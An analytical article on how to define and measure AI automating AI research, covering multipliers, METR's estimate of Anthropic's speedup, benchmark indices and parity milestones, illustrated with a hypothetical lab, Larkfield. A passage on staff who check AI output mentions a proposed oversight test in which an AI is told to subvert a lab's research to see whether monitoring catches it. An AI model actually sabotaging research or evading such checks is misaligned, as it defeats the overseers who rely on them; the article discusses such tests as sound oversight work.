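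Chan and colleagues propose that staff fill in a short survey whenever they make a major decision, such as launching a training run or dividing compute between teams. The survey would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant change. A director who always follows the model's recommendation still has the authority to refuse it, but in practice the model is doing most of the deciding. The survey depends on honest answers, and researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

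OpenAI says people there still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AI can evidently contribute ideas well before people let it decide which ones to pursue.

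### Four hard cases

Suppose Larkfield automates most of its coding and grows from 100 researchers to 120. Whether AI has replaced staff depends on how many people the lab would have needed to do the same research without it. If it would have needed 200, AI is doing the work of 80 people the lab never hired. Nobody can observe how many people it would have needed, but hiring plans made before the lab adopted agents would give some idea, especially if the lab cancelled openings and recorded why. Substitution is therefore harder to establish than delegation, and a report of "no job losses" does not rule it out.

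AI may also do work that nobody did before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so counting it as four years of replaced labour would be wrong. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog objects to "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

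The share of work done by AI can depend heavily on which work is counted. Suppose Larkfield's staff used to do 1,000 hours of work a week. AI takes over 200 of those hours and also does new clean-up work that would have taken people 3,000 hours. It now does 80% of the total (3,200 of 4,000 hours' worth), but only 20% of what the staff did before. The 20% figure is a better measure of how far AI has replaced staff, although a fixed list of old tasks will go out of date as research changes. Anthropic tried to deal with the same problem in a March 2026 poll by asking 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic expects is somewhat too high.

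A lab might deploy a poor system for show. Larkfield could announce that a model now chooses its experiments while researchers quietly redo the choices. Staff would still be doing the work, and a deployment definition can exclude such cases by requiring that the lab use the output without people repeating the task. It should not require that the output be good, because a lab can deploy a system that isn't capable of doing the work well. If Larkfield dismissed the researchers and followed the model's bad choices, it would be using AI in place of staff, and its research would suffer.

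The fourth case concerns staff who stay on only to check AI's output. Anthropic expects its own engineers to end up in this role, since it thinks people will stop writing code once AI's code is as good as theirs. Whether AI has replaced these people depends on what their checking achieves. They are still doing research if they send back a third of the work with reasons. If they approve everything, AI is probably making the decisions, but a low rejection rate does not prove that, because catching one serious fault in a thousand pieces of work could save a very expensive training run. A lab can find out by planting known faults and counting how many the checkers notice. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a lab instructs an AI system to subvert its research and measures how often its oversight catches the attempts.

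Anthropic already faces pressure to check less, because human code review has become a bottleneck there. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a good reason to add an automated check, but if the lab dropped human review, it would move from delegating work to letting AI make decisions that no person had approved, perhaps without anyone at the lab intending that change.

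### Arguments for and against the deployment definition

The best argument for a deployment definition is that deployment leaves records, while a capability definition offers nothing comparable. Labs keep payrolls, track compute closely, and log code changes, and AI agents leave far more detailed traces of their work than people do. An auditor can therefore expect to find out whether a person or an AI did a particular task in a given month.

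One objection is that a lab can change the record without changing the work. It can raise AI's share of code by letting agents write longer code, or keep human approval in the record by having someone press a button. Labs have reasons to raise or lower the figures. A high figure may impress investors, but Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention.

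Using several records at once makes this harder. A lab that claims people still do the research would struggle to explain why its researchers spend their days reviewing agents' output while internal inference takes up a growing share of its compute. Outside auditors can also pick tasks at random and trace who did them. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations to check metrics such as these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

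Even when records are accurate and open to an auditor, both the auditor and the lab may be unsure how to interpret them. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the October 2026 assessment, and reports that much of it had multiple plausible interpretations.

Even honest records of AI's share of the work might not reveal a large change in the pace of research. AI might do nearly all of a lab's research by hours while the whole process is held up by one human activity, such as setting the direction. If that activity takes up 2% of staff time, handing it to AI raises AI's share of tasks by two percentage points. Chan and colleagues point out that this could still speed up progress dramatically. Detecting the speedup would require measuring the pace of progress itself.

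## What it means that AI speeds up algorithmic progress

If a lab announces that AI has made its research twice as fast, it could mean that its researchers get twice as much done, that it finds better algorithms at twice the old rate, or that its models improve at twice the old rate. Doubling the rate at which models improve would be a much bigger change than doubling what researchers get done. An effect definition therefore has to specify what has sped up and by how much.

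### Three multipliers

The labour multiplier is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything to produce as much without AI as they do with it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a multiplier of 4 means that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Cotra points out that a multiplier of ten is worth more than having ten times as many staff, because ten people do not get ten times as much done per hour as one.

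The algorithmic multiplier is the pace of algorithmic progress with AI divided by the pace without it. The overall multiplier is the same ratio for all capability progress, from algorithms and compute together. If AI does not change how fast a lab adds training compute, then

M = 1 + s(A − 1),

where M is the overall multiplier, A is the algorithmic multiplier, and s is the share of growth in effective compute that would come from algorithms without AI's help, measured in logarithms.

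If Larkfield triples its training compute and doubles its efficiency in a year, as the lab in the earlier example did, s is log 2 ÷ log 6, or about 0.39. This is why doubling the pace of algorithmic progress raised the overall pace by a factor of only 1.4. To double the overall pace, AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1 + 1/s, or about 3.6. Cotra estimates that a real lab would need a factor of 2.5 to 3, which implies that algorithms supply between half and two thirds of the growth.

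A rise in the labour multiplier has an even weaker effect, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a labour multiplier of 1.6 would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. So a lab where "research is twice as fast" might have models that improve twice as fast as before, or only slightly faster.

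### METR's trials with developers

In principle, an experimenter can measure the labour multiplier directly by giving people similar tasks, letting them use AI on some, and comparing the times. METR did this in 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The tasks took about 20% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. At those rates, a task that would have taken ten hours without AI took about twelve, which gives a multiplier of 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.8. The developers' belief implies that it took about eight hours, which would give a multiplier of 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25.

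According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), new data suggest that more recent models materially speed developers up instead of slowing them down. METR also now considers the method unreliable. Some developers declined to join the follow-up study, or kept some of their work out of it, because they expected AI to speed that work up. The raw data therefore probably understate the true speedup.

Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time for a single task is misleading. Suppose a developer has four tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and gives each one to a separate agent that needs three hours. Every task takes 50% longer, but the developer has all four results after three hours instead of eight.

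The 2025 trial is still a good reason to discount people's estimates of their own speedup. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer the speedup from the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic instead. If each line is as good and as concise as lines were before 2025, all of Kwa's economic models give a labour multiplier above 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The quality assumption looks especially weak, given Anthropic's own doubts about the eightfold figure.

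### A measure, a baseline and a cause

None of this shows whether the models are improving faster. Showing that they are requires a measure of progress and a baseline pace for comparison. Showing that AI is responsible also requires ruling out other causes, such as more compute, more staff or a lucky idea.

The usual public measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. It puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Analysts have to estimate both ability and difficulty from the scores, and their assumptions affect the trend. For example, a rise from 90% to 95% on a test is a big gain in ability if the last unsolved questions are very hard, but a small one if they are only slightly harder than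 the rest.

An index like this is evidence about the overall multiplier, because a higher score can come from better algorithms or from more compute. Estimating the algorithmic multiplier also requires removing the contribution of compute.

OpenAI's November 2026 report lists its own version of the index, the "OpenAI ECI", as an output of research, along with lines of code changed and experiments. Of the three, only the index measures how good the models are. A lab could run twice as many experiments and learn nothing from the extra ones. In September, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

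The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimated speedup. When Anthropic fitted a trend to its own scores in April 2026, it found a speedup of about 1.9 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and about 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. With the later starting point, the new trend depended almost entirely on one very strong model, Mythos Preview. A slow period just before the faster trend also makes the speedup look bigger. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy addresses this by comparing the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.

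The causes of a jump in scores are harder to separate. Todd thought the jump in Anthropic's scores with Mythos Preview most likely came from chance, from Anthropic catching up after lagging behind, or from an unusually large amount of training compute, which the company could not keep increasing at the same rate. Todd considered it less likely that the model had learned general skills for acting as an agent, or that AI had made the researchers much more productive. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited human research with the gains it could identify.

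A single lucky idea can also look like a change of pace. Suppose someone at Larkfield finds a trick that halves the compute needed for training, which is as much algorithmic progress as the lab usually makes in a year. The pace doubles that year, then returns to normal the next. Analysts need scores from several models after the break to distinguish a lasting change from a one-time jump.

Even a lasting acceleration might have nothing to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The rate for models without this ability is 6 points a year. Progress more than doubled in speed because people found a better way to train models. In a separate analysis of four capability measures, Epoch AI likewise attributes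 the faster progress on three of them to reasoning models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

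METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything that was not public. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. The baseline covers nineteen months, although AP and Cotra both describe it as the previous year. The team's estimates from benchmark scores use AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

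| Analysis | New pace ÷ old pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

In the main analysis, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in a single year. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. METR got the range of 1.1 to 2.9 by varying its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Someone with only the index could therefore reasonably believe that the pace of progress had hardly increased or that it had nearly tripled.

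METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing its models with theirs could hide some of its progress.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. Hiring was harder to rule out, and one Anthropic researcher called it probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. METR stressed how uncertain this guess was, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

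The 80% does not translate directly into an overall multiplier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 relative to the historical pace. One way to get there is to take 80% of the 0.9 by which the pace has risen, which gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

The overall multiplier instead compares today's pace with what today's pace would be without AI. If the other 20% of the rise came from hiring and similar causes, the lab without AI would be moving at 1.18 times its old pace, and the overall multiplier would be

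1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

If we still assume that AI's share is 80% but use METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the multiplier could be about 1.2 to 2.1. The labour multiplier would have to be considerably higher than any of these figures.

Outsiders have much less evidence about the cause of the speedup than about the speedup itself. METR published its index estimates, but according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the continuing speedup. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,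 wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The conclusion also covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and gains on those may not carry over to messier work. Naam finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete inside the company at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. This is a reason to be cautious about what the speedup means in practice, although the finding concerns another company's models.

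### Why the public index showed a steady trend

As of August 2026, Epoch AI's own index showed no sign of a recent speedup. The best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. Epoch tracked the best public model from any company, while METR tracked one company's models, including unreleased ones, so the two findings may not conflict.

Suppose one lab's best model scores 150 and improves by 14 points a year. A second lab's best model scores 144, and the lab has just doubled its pace from 10 points a year to 20. After a year both labs are at 164. The best score in the industry has risen by 14 points, the same as before, even though the second lab has been improving twice as fast all year. The industry's best score starts to rise faster only once the second lab takes the lead.

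Something like this seems to have happened. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the index by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and so they became the industry's frontier. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, which let Anthropic catch up. According to nostalgebraist, this second change is visible in Epoch's ordinary index, without Anthropic's internal scores.

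nostalgebraist suggests that the two changes may have the same cause. Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning may have sped up OpenAI first and Anthropic about a year later. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. The argument has some force, since OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so the fact that Anthropic's has lasted does not by itself point to AI.

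METR agrees with nostalgebraist that other causes mattered a lot in late 2025, and disagrees mainly about why Anthropic was still improving so fast a year later. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and on the compute Anthropic used for it, and nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give METR's judgement more weight. But the public evidence does not rule out a late gain from reinforcement learning.

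Mowshowitz reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised an estimate of Anthropic's speedup to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the earlier documentation for one of its Haiku models. Because the internal models continue the faster trend, they make it less plausible that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The public models alone leave that possibility open.

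Measuring the pace of progress requires dates as well as scores. METR could use the day when most Anthropic employees got access to a model, but outsiders have to use its release date. If Larkfield always released its models six months after its staff got them, the public trend would have the right slope, but any change in slope would appear six months late. If the delay grew from two months to six, the slope would be wrong too. A 20-point gain that took a year inside the lab would appear to take sixteen months, so 20 points a year would look like 15.

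The indices may also contain different tests. Todd guesses that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's. If so, a lab that improved mainly at coding would speed up more on Anthropic's index. Coding matters more than mathematics for whether AI can speed up AI research, so Anthropic's index is probably better for judging that, though outsiders cannot check it as easily.

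### Speedup without replacement, and replacement without speedup

An effect definition can count a lab as automated even when AI has not replaced anyone. One researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they tried far more. Suppose the same happens at Larkfield. All 100 researchers keep their jobs and still choose every idea, but they test three times as many, and algorithmic progress doubles. Larkfield has then automated its research under an effect definition that requires algorithmic progress to at least double, but has automated none of it under a definition that requires AI to replace staff.

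The case resembles what METR found at Anthropic, where AI was mainly helping people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. The case also matters for risk. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument had missed the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. An effect definition covers such an acceleration, though "accelerated" describes Larkfield's research more accurately than "automated".

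In the opposite case, AI does all of a lab's research and the pace stays the same. Cotra explains that this could happen because each improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easier ideas, and labs have kept up their pace only by adding staff and compute. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes Larkfield twice as much research effort as the one before, and the lab has managed one doubling a year by doubling its effort every year. It then replaces all its researchers with AI, which doubles the lab's research effort once more. Efficiency doubles that year, as it did the year before.

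Larkfield's progress is no faster than in the previous year, so Larkfield would not count as automated under a definition with a historical baseline, even with no researchers left. But its progress is twice as fast as it would have been if Larkfield had kept its old staff and added no one, because the staff would have needed two years for the same doubling. The algorithmic multiplier is defined relative to the pace without AI, so it is 2 here, although it would be 1 on a historical baseline.

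A lab can look up only the historical baseline. To estimate the other baseline, Larkfield would have to guess how many people it would have hired without AI and how quickly they would have found new ideas. Making some teams work without AI for three months would have helped only a little, because they would have been out of practice at writing their own code and would still have benefited from whatever AI had discovered elsewhere in the lab.

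## Definitions that imagine removing the humans or adding the AI

Several widely used definitions rest on comparisons that a lab cannot observe, such as how fast it would have moved without AI. To apply them, a forecaster imagines removing a lab's staff, or adding an AI system, and estimates how much the pace of research would change. These definitions describe a capability, because a system can meet them whether or not any lab makes the change. But their threshold is the size of the effect on research pace, whereas the threshold in a pure capability definition would be the work a system can do.

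### Dismissing the staff

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed in January 2026 that AI research should count as fully automated if dismissing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its technical progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the figure is fairly arbitrary. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sets it at about 5% in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

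Cotra guesses that in a lab near this point, researchers would set broad goals for teams of thousands of agents, with each goal worth several years of one person's work. The agents would run dozens of experiments on hundreds of chips. The test involves removing these researchers too, and the lab passes only if AI could then set the goals itself, or work without such goals, with the pace falling by less than a quarter.

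Whether a lab passes this kind of test can depend on which people are removed. Cotra's version removes the technical staff. Greenblatt's version, for a related milestone, removes everyone who can program or has done machine learning research. If Larkfield's head of finance is a former researcher who could fix a stalled training run, the lab would pass Cotra's version more easily because the head of finance would stay.

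The result of the test also depends on where the progress comes from. Larkfield triples its training compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency each year, so added compute accounts for about 61% of its growth in effective compute. Suppose its AI could repeat last year's training methods on more chips but not improve them. Dismissing the staff would then slow overall progress by only 39%. To keep the slowdown below 25%, the AI would need to maintain just over a third of the old pace of algorithmic progress. If the test counted only algorithmic progress, the AI would need to maintain three quarters of that pace. This stricter version seems closer to what people mean by automating research, because buying chips is not research.

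### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A single threshold says little about a lab that is far from it. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, therefore distinguishes three grades:

- Adequacy: AI without people makes some progress, however slow.
- Parity: losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people would.
- Supremacy: research would speed up if the people left.

Cotra applies the grades to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, for a total of six milestones. No major sector of the economy has reached even adequacy, because machines have always needed people to run them. Chess has reached supremacy because, as Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence, a person on a team with a chess computer weakens the team unless they accept its every move.

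Suppose Larkfield measures its research output in points, and its analysts somehow know what the output would be without AI or without people.

| | With both | Without AI | Without people | Loss from removing AI | Loss from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 100 | 30 | 5 | 70% | 95% |
| Later | 300 | 30 | 60 | 90% | 80% |

At the earlier date, Larkfield has reached adequacy, because AI alone would produce 5 points instead of none. It has not reached parity, because people alone would produce 30. At the later date, AI alone would produce 60, twice as much as people alone, so the lab has reached parity.

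Even then, Larkfield produces five times as much with its people as without them. To pass Cotra's 25% test, AI alone would have to produce more than 225 points. Greenblatt's 5% test would require about 285, and supremacy more than 300. Better AI would probably also increase what people and AI produce together, which would raise these thresholds.

Other forecasters use variants of parity. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) applies parity to coding. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For research as a whole, Lifland and colleagues use the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. A company reaches it, roughly, when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. If such a team would produce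 80 points at Larkfield, the later AI, which produces 60, has reached parity with the lab's own staff but is not yet a Superhuman AI Researcher.

### Why the two losses need not add up to 100%

A lab that would lose 70% of its output without AI may depend on people for much more than the other 30%. At Larkfield's earlier date, removing AI reduces output by 70% and removing the people reduces it by 95%, so the two losses add up to 165%. People and AI are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. Much of the output needs both, so it is counted in both losses.

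Cotra uses farming as an example. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, because tractors can't till fields by themselves. Farm machines are therefore enormously valuable but not adequate.

In general,

sum of the losses = 200% − (output without AI + output without people) ÷ output with both.

The sum is 100% only when what people would produce alone and what AI would produce alone add up to what they produce together, as with two typists working on different letters. The sum can also be lower. Suppose Larkfield has so few chips that it can run very few experiments, and that people and AI are each good at picking the best ones. The lab might produce 100 points with both, 90 without AI and 80 without people. Removing the people reduces output by 20%, so Larkfield passes the 25% test. But it has not reached parity, because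 removing AI reduces output by only 10%.

This can happen only while AI adds little. People alone produce the combined output divided by the multiplier that AI provides. If the multiplier is 4/3, people alone produce 75% of the combined output, which is also what the 25% test requires of AI alone. With a higher multiplier, the 25% test is harder to pass than parity. METR's findings suggest an overall multiplier of about 1.6 at Anthropic, so removing AI would slow progress there by about 38%. Parity would then require AI alone to maintain more than 62% of the present pace, close to the 25% test's 75%. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra likewise expects parity and the 25% test to arrive at similar times. At Larkfield's later date the multiplier is 10, so parity requires only a tenth of the combined output and the two milestones are far apart.

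The 38% does not indicate how Anthropic would do without its people. A lab's AI multiplier could rise for years while AI remained unable to do any research on its own.

### Adding the AI

Greenblatt's earlier *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (December 2024) proposes a scale based on imagining the AI added to a company. The scale grades an AI system by the labour multiplier that an AI company could get from it, whether or not any company does. A system is a "3x AI" if it would be worth as much as making the staff three times faster.

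Greenblatt specifies several conditions that capability claims often leave open. The company uses the system widely and gets a reasonable time to adapt to it, such as six months. Nobody improves the system's fine-tuning or elicitation during that time, so the delay only allows for people learning to use the AI. The company spends as much on running AI assistants as on salaries. The comparison is with employees who have only the AI publicly available in January 2023.

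The first two levels are "3x AIs" and "10x AIs". Greenblatt guessed that a 3x AI would generally seem about as smart as a fairly junior engineer, though far more knowledgeable, and that a 10x AI would generally seem about as smart as a median engineer at a top AI company. The next level is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all work that people can do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. The last level, AI that is very generally superhuman, has no precise definition.

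Measuring labour instead of overall progress keeps a model's level from depending too much on which company uses it. If Larkfield and a rival with ten times as many chips used the same model, the rival's research might speed up much more. Greenblatt would still want to give the model a single level, because the levels are meant for discussing how dangerous a model might be and which precautions would work.

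Greenblatt's own conversion shows how much the surroundings matter. It assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from software and that a shortage of compute removes a quarter of the benefit of faster labour. A 3x AI adds 2 to the pace of labour, of which 1.5 survives, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of

0.4 × (1 + 1.5) + 0.6 = 1.6.

With the same AI, the result would be 1.8 if there were no shortage and 1.4 if the shortage removed half the benefit.

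### Work that people never did

A commenter on the post raised a problem with counting everything that AI contributes. Labs use other AIs to generate data and grade answers when they train reasoning models. Without that help, a lab might be unable to build such models even if its employees worked twice as fast. The model that generated the data and graded the answers would then have been more than a 2x AI, although nobody thought of it as doing half a researcher's job.

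Greenblatt replied that the definition covers only work that employees do or would typically do, and conceded that this makes it less precise. The commenter then pointed out the opposite problem, that the definition could underrate an AI that is mediocre at researchers' usual tasks but extremely good at mass-producing reinforcement learning environments, the practice problems on which models train. Suppose Larkfield's staff used to build twenty environments a week, and a new model builds fifty thousand good ones. If Larkfield would never have hired people to build so many, most of this work doesn't count, and the model might rate as a 1.2x AI even while transforming the lab's progress.

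The commenter suggested fixing the definition by letting either of two conditions satisfy it. The AI could double the speed of work that people would otherwise do, or overall AI progress could be more than 1.5 times as fast, "due to AI usage, or maybe just for whatever reason". The second condition would cover Larkfield's new model. But it is an effect definition, so it again depends on chips and on a lab's choices, which Greenblatt wanted to avoid. If any cause counts, a lab could meet the condition by opening a large data centre. Counting only AI's contribution would prevent that, but it would require working out how much of the speedup AI had caused.

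Greenblatt also mentioned a narrower alternative that counts only how much AI speeds up research engineering. Experimenters could in principle measure this speedup in trials, but the measure would leave out the new model's contribution.

Parity has a related weakness, because removing "the AI" from Larkfield could mean taking away only its coding agents or also the models that generate its training data. If removing both cut the lab's output from 30 points to 2, AI that produced only 5 points on its own would already have reached parity. Redwood Research specifies what the company loses by having it go back to AI from around 2020, but this also makes parity easier to reach, because modern training methods depend so heavily on modern models.

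### Experiments that nobody runs

A lab is unlikely to remove its researchers as a test, especially at adequacy, when Larkfield would lose 95% of its output. Cotra therefore thinks that adequacy could pass unnoticed. In April 2026 Cotra expected agents left to themselves to get stuck within weeks, but thought it possible that tens of thousands of them, writing huge amounts of terrible code, would advance the field a little over several years. A one-month trial could not rule out such slow progress. Agents might also do well at first by working through ideas that people had left behind, then stall when those ran out, so a removal test needs a stated duration.

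Removing the humans can be tested on a smaller scale. In early 2026, Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for agents, then had them work on large software projects with little help. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On one hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, held back mostly by poor ideas and poor choices about which to pursue. Greenblatt thought that 15 minutes of human tips for each day the agents ran would greatly improve the results. Removing people could therefore eliminate a large share of the output even if they supplied only a tiny share of the hours.

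Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects this pattern to last. On this view, AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to specify. A lab could then automate 100% of its tasks and still stall without its staff. If Narayanan is right, a removal test would be a much better guide than the share of tasks automated. But the trials have limits, because agents on one project can borrow ideas from researchers elsewhere in the lab, and an agent that can finish a project might not know which one to start next.

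Surveys can also help estimate how close AI is to parity. OpenAI asked people how much of a team's headcount they would trade for access to agents. The median answer was 40%, and parity would correspond to 100%. But such answers are guesses, and the last few colleagues are probably much harder to replace than the first few.

These imagined experiments are attractive because their results need not depend on what a lab has chosen to deploy. A removal test could count Larkfield's model in March, when it was idle. But the wording needs care, because with the model idle, Larkfield's output "with both" is just what its people produce, say 30 points. If the model could produce 60 alone, replacing the staff would double the output, and Larkfield would appear to have reached supremacy, even if people and AI working together could produce 300.

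The comparison should therefore be with the best use the lab could make of both. The AI also needs time to take over, because a model with no access to the codebase would produce nothing the day after the staff were dismissed. Greenblatt's six months of integration would fit Cotra's test well, provided the staff spend them connecting the model to the lab's systems rather than writing down all the research decisions it will need to make after they leave.

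## From the share of tasks automated to the speed of progress

No lab will dismiss its researchers as a test, so forecasters often start from the share of research tasks that AI does, which a lab can count, and try to calculate the speed of progress from that. The share alone is not enough to determine the speed. If a lab reports that AI does 90% of its research, its models could be improving more than three times as fast as they would without AI, or only about 15% faster.

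### What the 90% is a share of

Calculating the share of tasks automated requires a list of tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty, in six categories. It is named after O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. The category for running things, for example, includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large computing clusters healthy. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. A rating of 4 is close to what Anthropic means when it says that Claude "leads" a task.

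Suppose Larkfield has a list of 60 tasks and AI now does 54 of them, or 90%. People still do the other six, which include choosing which methods go into the next large training run. Those six tasks took up 30% of staff time before AI, so AI has taken over only 70% of the work as measured by time.

A count also depends on how finely the work is divided. Epoch AI splits a task if its parts might be automated at very different times, which makes sense for tracking progress. But if Larkfield split one of its six human tasks into ten, AI's share by number would fall from 90% to 78% with no change at the lab. Some tasks may also disappear. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can share them with each other in other ways.

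Weighting tasks by value is hard. Larkfield would lose nearly all its progress if nobody chose experiments, and also if nobody ran them, so the loss from dropping a task doesn't show how to weight the two. A better measure is the value of an extra hour on each task. In a lab that divides its staff's time well, that value is about the same for every task, since otherwise people would move to the more valuable one. The time staff spent on each task before AI is then a reasonable proxy for its value, and it is also the weighting needed to calculate speed.

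Measuring the share of work automated by the time tasks take after AI is introduced would be misleading. If AI does 90 hours of human work in nine hours and people still need ten hours for the rest, AI accounts for only 47% of the time now spent, even though it has taken over 90% of the original hours.

### The bottleneck formula

Let f be the share of staff time, before AI, that went on tasks AI now does, and let s be how many times faster those tasks now go. Then

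speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

A project at Larkfield used to take 100 hours. AI now does 90 hours of that work ten times as fast, in nine hours, and people still take ten hours to do the rest. The project now takes 19 hours, so the speed-up is 100 ÷ 19, or about 5.3. This calculation uses a formula from computing known as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) explains that the part of a job that cannot run in parallel limits how much faster the whole job can go.

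| Share of earlier staff time (f) | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

AI that did 90% of the work would make it ten times as fast only if AI's part took no time. This is one reason Redwood Research warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a labour multiplier of ten. If tasks took 20% longer with AI, as they did in METR's 2025 trial with developers, using AI for 90% of the work would slow it to about 0.85 times its old speed.

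The value of s must take into account the time people spend instructing AI and checking its output. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work by hand, s cannot be more than 5, however fast the agents are. With 90% of tasks automated, the overall speed-up then cannot be more than 3.6.

Better AI can raise s, f or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model where better technology gets more research out of each unit of compute and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. When AI is already fast, shrinking the human share speeds up research much more than making the AI faster. With 90% of tasks automated and AI a hundred times as fast as people, the overall speed-up is 9.2. Doubling the AI's speed raises it to 9.6, while halving the human share to 5% raises it to 16.8.

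The formula assumes that people wait while AI works. If Larkfield's researchers use that time to do their part of other projects, each project still takes 19 hours, but each researcher can finish a project for every ten hours they work. The lab then completes ten times as many projects as before.

### From labour to overall progress

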